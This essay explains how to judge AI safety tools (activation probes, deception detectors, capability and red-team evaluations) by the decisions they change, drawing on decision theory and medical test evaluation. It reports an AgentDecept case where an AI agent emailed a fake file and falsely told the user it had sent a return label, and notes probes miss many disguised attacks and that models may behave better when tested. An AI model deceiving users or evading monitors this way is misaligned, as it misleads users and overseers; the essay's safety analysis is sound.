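# Judging AI safety tools by the decisions they change

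## The tools, their accuracy scores, and the decisions they inform

An AI safety tool is any method that produces evidence about whether an AI model is dangerous. Developers, governments and independent researchers run these tools on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, before and after release. Some tools analyze the numbers inside a model, some analyze the text it writes, and some test whether it can complete a hard task.

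Researchers mostly score these tools on accuracy, meaning how often a tool is right about, for example, whether a statement is a lie or a request seeks help with a cyberattack. Developers use the tools to help them decide whether to hold a model back, block a request or fix a fault. Even an accurate result prevents no harm if it doesn't affect what people do, and it can also lead them to act badly. This is a reason to judge safety tools by the decisions they change and whether those changes are for the better.

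### Probes, deception detectors and capability tests

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to catch prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, processes the prompt, and the probe turns the activations at one middle layer into a single score. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies the activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) by a fixed set of learned weights, then averages over the prompt. If the score exceeds a threshold preset by the developer, the system can step in before the model answers. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues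 put the amount at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model would need to read the same prompt.

A deception detector estimates whether a model is misleading its user or developer. For *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one from runs in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) did everyday office and shopping tasks under various kinds of pressure. In one run, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it created a text file with the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language-model judge compared each agent's reports with the log of what the agent had seen and done, and labelled the misleading ones. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations to predict the judge's labels. This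 detector is therefore also a probe, though other detectors use only the text. It scores how closely a run resembles runs the judge labelled deceptive, but does not measure intent. Any mistakes the judge made carry over into the detector's accuracy figures.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that internal tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, had shown large advances in coding and hacking. Based on expert judgement as well as test scores, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from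 a high-level goal alone.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides capability tests into tests of a model's output and tests of what people can do with the model. A benchmark, for example, grades answers to a fixed set of questions, while an uplift study compares how well people complete a task with and without the model. Both measure proxies for real-world risk. Nobody tests for biological weapons risk by carrying out an attack, so evaluators measure things like planning time in a hypothetical scenario. They can't tell from a high score how much more dangerous a real attacker would become.

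### What the accuracy scores measure

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases a tool flags, and specificity is the share of good cases it leaves unflagged. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their main experiments flagged 91.4% of short attack prompts and left 99.3% of ordinary coding prompts alone. Those are good numbers, but they do not answer the question facing whoever receives an alert, which is whether this one is real. The share of flagged cases that are really bad is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the base rate, meaning how common the bad case is before any test:

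positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks, of which the probe flags about 91. It also flags 0.7% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 7,000. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is therefore 1.3%. If one prompt in ten were an attack, and the probe's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, that share would be 94%.

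Sensitivity also depends on the type of attack. This probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that a second model had disguised inside a story.

Most tools produce a score, so sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise this trade-off in one number, the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

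AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the detector works at the one threshold a developer will use. The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained to spot outright false claims has an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it catches 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At 2% it catches 56.8%, and at 5% it catches all of them. The test included only 37 deceptive runs, so each one changes the result by nearly three percentage points, and the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a developer who could accept only a 1% false alarm rate would have missed about four out of five deceptive runs, despite the detector's near-perfect AUROC.

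AUROC also ignores the base rate, because it compares bad cases with good ones regardless of how many there are of each. In the same benchmark, the judge found deception in 24.8% of the runs it could decide for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in none of the 472 it could decide for Claude Opus 5. Every alarm on those Claude Opus 5 runs would be false, whatever the detector's AUROC.

The choice of tool also depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues assigned explicit weights when they chose thresholds: 5 for a missed attack, 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and because they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user. One of their probes had the lowest miss rate, or tied for it, on four of the five sets of attacks, yet it came second to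 last among sixteen classifiers because it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. A developer who gave misses more weight would have ranked it higher. *Beyond Accuracy* (Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook, 2025) describes a similar method for choosing between medical tests for infections. The framework, called BED-FRAME, combines a test's accuracy with the local prevalence of resistant bacteria and a survey of clinicians on how much a missed case matters.

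### The decisions a result can change

The smallest decision is whether to block one request, which software makes in an instant. A developer can also add a safeguard, retrain the model, restrict access to vetted customers, delay the release, or go ahead with it. A government can require a licence. Either can fund a line of research. A wrongly blocked request irritates one user, while a wrongly delayed model may lose a company a great deal of money and deprive its customers of months of use. A tool accurate enough to justify blocking a request may therefore not be nearly accurate enough to justify delaying a release. A developer can also use a score to decide which prompts to check further. In one of the Google DeepMind designs, the probe alone classifies prompts with extreme scores, and the uncertain 8% go to a slower and more expensive language model.

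Outsiders learn about the larger decisions mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models on tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) noted in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that a dangerous level of skill at automating AI research was becoming harder to rule out, so it committed to writing separate reports on sabotage risk.

A company safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model acquires them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of these frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for new protections and are unrelated to the threshold on a probe's score. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

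These frameworks differ in how tightly they tie a result to an action. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For models with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, it requires safeguards during development as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also pairs thresholds with protections. For a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans classifiers that screen requests, access controls for trusted users, and security measures. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. People have to argue from the test results to the conclusion, so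 the same result could lead to different decisions.

### A ladder from accuracy to benefit

Radiologists faced the same problem with scanners. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) arranges the ways of judging a scan into six levels, from image quality to benefit to society. Researchers have since adapted the scheme to other tests, including DNA sequencing in *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*. It can be adapted fairly easily to AI safety tools too.

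| Rung | Medical imaging | AI safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the image clear and reliable? | Does the tool run reliably, and does the test draw out the model's full ability? |
| 2. Accuracy | Does the reading separate the sick from the healthy? | Does the tool separate dangerous cases from harmless ones? |
| 3. The clinician's thinking | Does the result change the diagnosis? | Does the result change a developer's or official's estimate of the risk? |
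| 4. Treatment | Does the result change the care plan? | Does the result change a decision, such as a release, a safeguard or a blocked request? |
| 5. Patient outcome | Does the patient do better? | Does the changed decision prevent harm? |
| 6. Benefit to society | Do the benefits justify the costs across the population? | Do the benefits outweigh the delay, expense and lost legitimate use, counting other developers' models too? |

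Each rung is necessary for the next but doesn't guarantee it. For example, Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026) write in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* that a high-quality MRI for back pain that didn't call for one is worth less than a poor head CT in a patient at high risk of bleeding in the skull, because only the CT is likely to affect treatment. They also cite a study of trauma patients in which doctors ordered 38% of CT scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. Those scans changed the care of only 2.2% of the patients who had them.

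"Necessary" here means necessary for doing good. An inaccurate detector can still change a decision. For example, a false alarm that delays a harmless model has in a sense reached the fourth rung without any support from the rungs below. A count of changed decisions is therefore only a surrogate outcome, something people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure, and it needs support from the rungs both below and above it.

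Evidence tends to be scarcer on the higher rungs of the ladder. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) applied the ladder to 100 AI products sold in Europe for reading medical images. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Of the 237 papers on the other 36, 65% measured the software's accuracy on its own, and only 18 products had any evidence from the third rung or higher. They also warn against always demanding evidence from every rung. They argue that when software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, accuracy may be enough, and further trials would mostly raise the price. This argument works when everyone already knows what to do with a correct answer. It applies reasonably well to a probe that blocks plain requests for attack code, but much less well to a deception score, because it is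 often unclear what a developer should do next.

### When a result has changed a decision

A changed decision is a choice that differs from the one the decision-maker would have made without the tool's result. That choice may differ from what they did in the past. Claeys and colleagues give the example of a test meant to reduce needless antibiotics in a hospital whose doctors already avoid them. The study finds no effect because the doctors had few needless prescriptions to cut. Similarly, a company that releases a model after a reassuring evaluation might have released it anyway. Decision theorists measure the difference a result makes by its value of information, which is the expected loss avoided by choosing after seeing the result instead of before.

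Medical researchers can randomise patients to see what happens without a test. A company releases a given model once, so the alternative has to come from the record. Three attribution checks make the inference less of a guess:

1. Was there a documented earlier plan? A launch date, a draft policy or a running programme shows what the decision-maker intended before the result arrived.
2. Did the decision-maker name the result as the reason? A statement from the time is better than a later recollection, though companies have an interest in crediting their own safety tests.
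3. Would another cause have been enough? Commercial trouble, a new law, a security incident or a shortage of computing power might have produced the same choice.

It is only partly clear whether the Astra tests changed OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. The pause implies that the work was under way or planned, although the announcement includes no earlier schedule. OpenAI cited the evaluations, together with expert assessments, as the reason. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decisions without the tests. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an incident like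 that is itself a reason to tighten security. The pause applied only to Astra, which is difficult to explain without the test results, but OpenAI might have introduced the stricter controls on capable models in general anyway.

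## The theory of when a test result is worth having

Decision theory can be used to calculate the value of a test result from how likely the model is to be unsafe, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how often the test flags a safe model or misses an unsafe one.

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is bad, meaning dangerous enough to hold back. Releasing a bad model would cause a loss of 100, and holding back a good one would cause a loss of 20 in revenue and use. Releasing a good model or holding back a bad one would cause no loss. Anyone who decides whether to release a model makes some trade-off of this kind, even if they never write it down. Many people would dispute putting public harm and lost revenue on one scale, and a government might choose very different numbers from a company's.

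Without a test, the developer should release the model, because the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 from releasing it and 0.90 × 20 = 18 from holding it.

### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability of the bad case above which the decision-maker should act differently. If the model has probability p of being bad, releasing it loses 100p on average and holding it loses 20(1 − p). These losses are equal when p is 1/6, or about 16.7%, so the developer should hold the model if p is higher and release it if p is lower.

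The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the general rule for medical treatment in 1975. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the US Institute of Medicine, gives it as:

action threshold = C / (C + B)

C is the cost of treating someone who does not have the disease, and B is the benefit of treating someone who does. For the developer, C is 20 and B is 100, so the threshold, C/(C+B), is 20/120, or about 17%. The threshold falls as the harm grows relative to the cost of the precaution. In the chapter's example, a patient may have a blood clot in the lung but is allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians would start anti-clotting drugs if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%, although most patients treated at that level of risk have no clot. By the same reasoning, the developer should hold a model with a 20% chance of being bad, even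 though four out of five such models are fine.

### Value of information

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the analysis of the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book from 1961 that Wiley reissued in 2000, and Ronald Howard extended it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a definition equivalent to this one:

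v(S) = min_d E[L(Y, d)] − E[ min_d E[L(Y, d) | S] ]

Y is the true state (here, whether the model is bad), d is the decision, L is the loss and S is the test result. The first term is the expected loss of the best decision made before seeing the test result, which for the developer is 10. The second is the expected loss if the developer makes the best decision after seeing the result, averaged over all possible results.

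A test that was never wrong would reduce the second term to 0, so perfect information is worth 10, and no real test can be worth more. If an evaluation would delay a release and the loss from the delay would exceed 10, the developer shouldn't run it, however accurate it is.

Suppose releasing is the best action after every possible result. Averaging the loss from releasing over all the results gives the same 10 the developer started with, so the two terms are equal and the test has zero value for this decision, even though the developer may have learned a good deal about the model. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* applies this to medicine, arguing that doctors should order a test only when its outcome could change the patient's care. A man with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and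 a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start drug treatment at well below 76%, so the test cannot change their decision about whether to start it.

The value of information is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes on Bayesian decision theory, states the stronger theorem that waiting for evidence is strictly better than deciding immediately if waiting has no downside and the evidence might change the decision. Both claims assume that the decision-maker uses the result as well as possible.

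### Three tests of the same model

Suppose the developer can run one of three tests, and will hold the model if the test flags it and release it otherwise. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Test B has a sensitivity of 0.40, so it misses more than half of bad models, but it rarely flags a good one because its specificity is 0.99. Test C is a coin toss, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.50.

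For test A, the chance that the model is bad and the test misses it is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, which contributes an expected loss of 1. The chance that the model is good and the test flags it is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, which contributes 3.6. The total expected loss is 4.6, compared with 10 without a test, so A is worth 5.4. The same steps give the other rows.

| Test | Accuracy | Decisions changed | Expected loss | Value if obeyed |
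|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always release) | 90% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| A | 81% | 27% | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 93.1% | 4.9% | 6.18 | 3.82 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 14 | −4 |
| Perfect test | 100% | 10% | 0 | 10 |

Test A is the most valuable of the three, but it ranks first on neither accuracy nor the number of decisions changed. B is the most accurate. Releasing every model is also more accurate than using A, because 90% of models are good and releasing them all is right 90% of the time. C, the coin toss, changes the most decisions, because the developer had planned to release and C produces the most holds. If people judged tools by this count, a toolmaker could improve its score by raising more false alarms.

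Test A is worth using even though two thirds of the holds it causes are mistakes. Of every 27 models it flags, only 9 are bad, but on average three holds save 100 once and waste 20 twice, for a net gain of 60. A flag from A raises the chance that the model is bad from 10% to 33%, well above the threshold of 1/6. A flag from C leaves the chance at 10%, so the developer should ignore test C, and its value would then be 0 instead of −4.

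In 1951 David Blackwell, building on earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, gave a strict definition of when one test, or experiment, is more informative than another. It must allow at least as good a result in every decision problem. Blackwell notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) that when there are only two states, such as good and bad, the comparison depends only on the two error rates. A and B both beat C by this standard, but neither beats the other, because A misses fewer bad models and B flags fewer good ones. Choosing between A and B therefore requires knowing the base rate and how bad each kind of error is.

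If only 1% of models are bad, the choice reverses, even though the tests are the same. A flag from test A then means a 4.3% chance that the model is bad, far below the 1/6 needed to justify a hold. The developer should release the model anyway, so A is worth nothing. A developer who held every model A flagged would lose 4.06 on average, compared with 1 from releasing everything. A flag from B still means a 29% chance, enough to justify a hold, and B is worth about 0.2.

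Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, described the range of starting probabilities over which a test is worth running. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. With the developer's costs and a free test, A is useful when the starting probability is between about 4% and 62%, and B when it is between about 0.5% and 25%. A is worth most, about 11.7, when the starting probability is 1/6, because the developer is then indifferent between the two actions. Any cost of testing narrows the range, and if running A cost 2, it would be worth using only between about 6% and 54%.

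### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often report the same comparison as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the base rate, and w is the odds at the action threshold. A threshold of 1/6 means odds of 1 to 5, so w is 0.2: one false alarm cancels a fifth of a caught bad model. For the three tests this gives:

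- A: 0.09 − 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.054
- B: 0.04 − 0.009 × 0.2 = 0.0382
- C: 0.05 − 0.45 × 0.2 = −0.04

Holding every model scores −0.08 and releasing every model scores 0. Catching one bad model avoids a loss of 100, and multiplying the three scores by 100 gives 5.4, 3.82 and −4, the values in the table. They match without further adjustment because the developer's default is to release. If the default were to hold everything, the value of a test would be its net benefit minus that of holding everything.

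Net benefit is measured in true positives. A score of 0.054 is as good as catching 5.4 bad models for every 100 tested, with no false alarms.

People rarely agree on the costs, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. In the example, suppose releasing a bad model costs 100, but the cost of holding a good one varies. If that cost is below about 1.4, the developer should hold every model. Test A is best between about 1.4 and 29, and test B is best between about 29 and 444. Above that, the developer should release without testing. If a company puts the cost at 10 and a regulator puts it at 25, both would choose A, so they don't need to settle their disagreement to pick a test. If the company put it at 40, it would choose B, and they would need to settle the disagreement first.

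Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through a hypothetical blood marker for prostate cancer. Of 100 men whose earlier blood test was abnormal, 25 have aggressive cancer. The marker is high in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. A urologist willing to do ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a risk threshold of 10%. At that threshold, using the marker to choose whom to biopsy has a net benefit of 16.4%, slightly below the 16.7% from biopsying everyone. This is because three of the 28 men with low readings, or 10.7%, have aggressive cancer, so even a low reading leaves a man's risk above the urologist's threshold. A reader couldn't tell this from the marker's sensitivity, which is 88%.

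A tool can also rank cases perfectly and still lead to bad decisions. Vickers and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten would leave its area under the curve unchanged, because the order of the patients stays the same. But a patient whose real risk was 40% would be told it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy. Similarly, if a developer reads a probe's score as a probability, its scale matters as well as its ranking. The score also can't guide a decision until someone has decided what probability would justify acting.

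Value of information also applies to the studies that measure a tool's accuracy. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) calculates how much net benefit people lose because a validation study was too small to show which strategy is best. Suppose test A's specificity in real use is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.65. Its value is then either 8.1 or 2.7, which still averages 5.4, so the developer should use A. But if the specificity is 0.65, B is better, with a value of 3.82. Knowing the specificity before choosing would raise the average value to 5.96, so a study to measure it would be worth up to 0.56 per release decision. Without B, the study would be worth nothing, because A is better than releasing everything at either specificity.

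### When the result confirms the plan

Test A flags nothing 73% of the time, and the developer releases the model as planned. All of the test's value comes from the other 27% of cases, where holding the model lowers the expected loss from 33.3 to 13.3, a reduction of 20. The average reduction across all cases is 0.27 × 20 = 5.4.

So a test that changed nothing on one occasion may still have been worth running, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that a smoke alarm was a waste of money. The developer has to judge the test by all the results that could have come up, because nobody knew beforehand which one would. A single release is therefore weak evidence about a tool's worth, but a long record is stronger. If a developer ran test A on ten unrelated models, each with a 10% chance of being bad, and held every model it flagged, the chance of never holding one would be only about 4%. An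 outsider who saw ten releases and no holds could reasonably suspect that bad models were rarer than the developer had thought, or that the developer was not acting on the flags.

### How large an evaluation must be

In many safety evaluations, testers repeatedly try to make a model do something harmful and count how often it does. If the model never fails in n independent trials, a standard approximation puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. A model that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a failure bound the rate near 1%. Bounding it at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

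Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026) connects this arithmetic to the decision. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful output. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate and an acceptable one half as high, and asks how far a run with no failures should shift the odds between them. The shift a decision-maker needs depends on the starting odds and on how harmful releasing an unsafe model would be compared with an unnecessary delay.

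With the developer's costs, that ratio is 5. At a 10% starting probability, the developer is already below the threshold and will release with or without a clean run. If the developer instead thinks the model is as likely bad as good, a clean run has to cut the odds to a fifth to justify release. If "bad" means failing one time in 100 and "good" means one time in 200, about 320 trials are enough. If the rates are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the developer needs about 322,000. Kaur considers a more cautious decision-maker, a regulator who starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a delay. That regulator would need 915 clean trials at a failure rate of one in 100, and 92,097 at one in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

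Small evaluations can still be useful. If the elevated failure rate is one in 100, a run of 520 prompts with no failures cuts the odds that the model has that rate by a factor of about 14. Even a run with one failure lowers those odds, because a model with the elevated rate would fail about five times on average. For a rarer harm, with an elevated rate of one in 10,000, a run with no failures lowers the odds by less than 3%, while one failure nearly doubles them. For rare harms, an evaluation of this size can therefore give a developer a reason to hold a model back, but almost never a reason to release it.

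These figures assume that trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions usually make the evaluation look more informative than it is. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, a set of prompts provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. Prompts may also differ from what users type, in which case a test with no failures doesn't limit how high the failure rate in deployment could be without some further argument linking the two.

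Improving the test procedure can help more than adding prompts. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that exposes 90% of unsafe models and produces a harmful result from only 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign would cut the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries. A developer who started from even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%, below the threshold. The campaign would be far less useful if it produced a harmful result from 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%. Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To measure the share of unsafe models that a real campaign exposes, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and their estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves better when it detects a test.

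### When an informative result makes decisions worse

Test C did harm because the developer acted on a result that carried no information. An informative result can also do harm if people combine it badly with what they already know. They make this mistake, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect, when they treat two pieces of evidence as independent even though they share a source. At a 1% base rate, one flag from test A raises the chance that the model is bad to 4.3%, and the developer should release it. Suppose a second team then reviews the same transcripts and reports the same problem. Its report adds no information, but a developer who counted it as a separate flag would put the chance at 17.0%, just over the threshold, and would hold a model that has a 95.7% chance of being fine. Amin and colleagues therefore measure the benefit of an AI recommendation by its marginal value,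 which is what it adds to the information a person already has, minus the harm from any mistakes in combining the two.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, September 2026) shows that information can worsen decisions even when everyone reasons correctly. In the paper's model, a person receives a free signal, chooses how much further investigation to pay for, and then acts. The signal may lead the person to stop investigating too soon.

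The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient is severely ill (a 10% chance), 1 if the patient is mildly ill (30%), and −3 in the remaining 60% of cases, where it is harmful. Not treating is worth 0. The doctor can investigate, at a cost that rises with how much uncertainty this removes.

With no signal, the doctor investigates before deciding, and the final decisions are worth 0.364 on average. If the doctor is given a free test that identifies severe illness perfectly, they treat every patient who tests positive. Investigating the other patients could only help by finding the mildly ill, and that gain doesn't cover the cost, so the doctor neither investigates nor treats them. The average value of the final decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.10 × 3 = 0.300.

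The doctor is still better off overall. The effort of investigating had reduced the doctor's payoff by 0.244, to a net 0.120, and the doctor now gets 0.300 without investigating. The loss appears only if we judge the final decisions and leave out that effort. Whether we should leave it out depends on who bears the consequences. If a developer pays for follow-up tests while the public bears most of the harm from a bad release, a result that saves the developer money can leave the public worse off. For example, a clean result on the most feared danger might end a broader search that would have found a lesser one.

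Chen and colleagues also prove when a signal cannot do harm. Their condition concerns a graph that shows, for each starting belief, how good the person's final decision will be after whatever investigation they choose to do. A signal replaces one starting belief with several possible ones that average out to it. If the graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it, this cannot lower the average quality of the decision, so no signal can do harm. If the graph is not convex, some signal will do harm from some starting belief.

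With only two possible states, the graph is always convex if the cost of investigating equals the expected reduction in some measure of uncertainty, so a developer who cares only whether a model is good or bad doesn't face this problem. It can arise with three states, as the doctor's case shows. Chen and colleagues also found that, under a standard entropy-based measure of cost, no signal does harm in classification problems where every category matters equally or there are only three categories. With four, a signal can draw attention towards a common but unimportant category and away from rarer, more serious ones.

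Making the signal more informative doesn't reliably solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that wherever a harmful signal exists, there is a way to improve it step by step, from no information to complete information, that makes decisions first worse and then better. A modest improvement in a test may discourage further investigation before the test is good enough to replace that investigation. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone assessing such a tool record the tests and reviews people carry out after seeing its results, as well as their final choices.

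## What medicine learned from trials of diagnostic tests

A value-of-information calculation requires figures for how much harm each decision would prevent or cause. Doctors often lack those figures. They may know how often a scan finds a tumour but not whether finding it helps the patient. Medical researchers have therefore worked out rules for how far to trust accuracy figures, and have run hundreds of randomised trials to see whether tests improve health.

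### How guideline panels rate a test

GRADE is a system for rating the quality of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Panels that write guidelines for doctors use it when deciding whether to recommend a treatment or test. In *GRADE*, Schünemann, Oxman and colleagues (2008) treat a test's accuracy as a surrogate for outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival, symptoms and quality of life. A good accuracy study starts with a high rating, but the panel lowers it if they are unsure what happens to patients after they get their results.

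By their criteria, a good accuracy study enrols patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. It gives all of them both the test and a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. If researchers instead compare severe cases with healthy volunteers, the test will probably look more accurate than it is.

The most direct way to find out whether a test helps is to randomise patients to have it or not, treat them using the results, and measure their health afterwards. Researchers did this with BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, in emergency patients who were short of breath. Those who had the test left hospital sooner and cost less to treat, with no increase in deaths or illness.

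When no such trial exists, a panel has to reason in two steps. It estimates how many patients the test would classify rightly and wrongly, then judges what would happen to each group. Schünemann and colleagues work through the case of coronary artery disease. The standard test is angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube into the arteries, and which very occasionally causes a heart attack or death. A CT scan avoids that risk, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 74%. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, the scan gives these results:

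| Result | Patients | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 192 | Drugs or procedures known to work |
| Disease missed | 8 | No treatment, and a higher risk of a heart attack |
| Healthy, cleared | 592 | Reassurance, and no angiography |
| Healthy, flagged | 208 | Anxiety, more tests and perhaps needless treatment |

More than half of the positive results are wrong. There is strong evidence about what happens to patients in three of the groups, but it is less clear how much harm comes to patients whose disease the scan misses. That uncertainty lowers the rating of the evidence from high to moderate, and unexplained differences between the accuracy studies lower it further. Schünemann and colleagues conclude that a panel could reasonably make a weak recommendation against the scan, even though it is cheaper and safer to perform.

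A more sensitive test doesn't always find more disease worth treating. CT finds more kidney stones than the older X-ray method, but the extra stones are smaller and more likely to pass without treatment. No randomised trial had measured outcomes in patients treated for these smaller stones, so the benefit of finding them was unknown. This much uncertainty would lower the rating of the evidence from high to low even if the accuracy studies had no flaws.

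### A chain as strong as its weakest link

*GRADE Guidelines* (Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to longer chains of evidence. Its main example is a World Health Organization guideline on screening women in poorer countries for precancerous changes of the cervix. The panel compared a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, with visual inspection, in which a health worker applies acetic acid to the cervix and looks for changes. The HPV test had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 84%, against 69% and 87% for visual inspection.

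| Link in the chain | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases each test finds | Five studies comparing both tests with a reference standard | High |
| Healthy women each test clears | The same five studies, which disagreed with one another | Moderate |
| Course of the disease in women whose disease the test misses | Follow-up studies, in which about 70% of cases persisted | Moderate |
| Benefit of freezing the abnormal tissue | Observational studies at high risk of bias | Very low |
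| Whole chain | | Very low |

The chain gets the rating of its weakest link, if that link is critical to the decision. Better studies of the HPV test's accuracy would not have raised the rating. The panel still made a recommendation, suggesting the HPV test wherever a country could afford it. People may have to make a decision even when the rating is low, and they can use the rating to judge how much confidence to have in it.

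The panel's model also illustrates the harm a sensitive test can lead to. Among a million women, 20,000 of whom have precancerous changes, the HPV test finds 19,000 of the cases and also flags 156,800 healthy women. One treatment is surgery to remove a cone of tissue, and about 0.9% of women who have this surgery bleed heavily. If surgeons operated on everyone the test flagged, about 1,600 women would bleed heavily, and nearly nine in ten of them would have had no precancerous changes to treat.

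Accuracy figures are sometimes enough to reject a test. A case study of tuberculosis testing in India estimated that replacing sputum microscopy with commercial blood tests would find 14,000 more cases and add 121,000 false diagnoses. The World Health Organization recommended strongly against the blood tests. Accuracy can also be enough to adopt a test that sorts patients the same way as the old one and is cheaper, easier or safer. A shorter dementia questionnaire that is as accurate as the long one saves time, and a trial isn't needed to show that patients benefit from the treatment that follows.

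### What the randomised trials found

In *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies* (2017), El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues searched MEDLINE, a database of medical research, for trials that compared ways of diagnosing patients with symptoms and reported at least one outcome important to patients. They drew a random sample of 7,500 from 56,912 records and found 103 eligible trials, which suggests that the database held about 780 such trials by the end of 2013.

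Of the 41 trials that reported deaths, one found a statistically significant difference, in favour of PET scans (imaging that shows how active tissue is) for suspected lung cancer. At the usual 5% cut-off, 41 trials of useless tests would produce about two significant results by chance, so this one result is no evidence that tests in general save lives. The trials are also poor evidence that tests don't save lives, because only two of the other 40 were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 25% fall in deaths.

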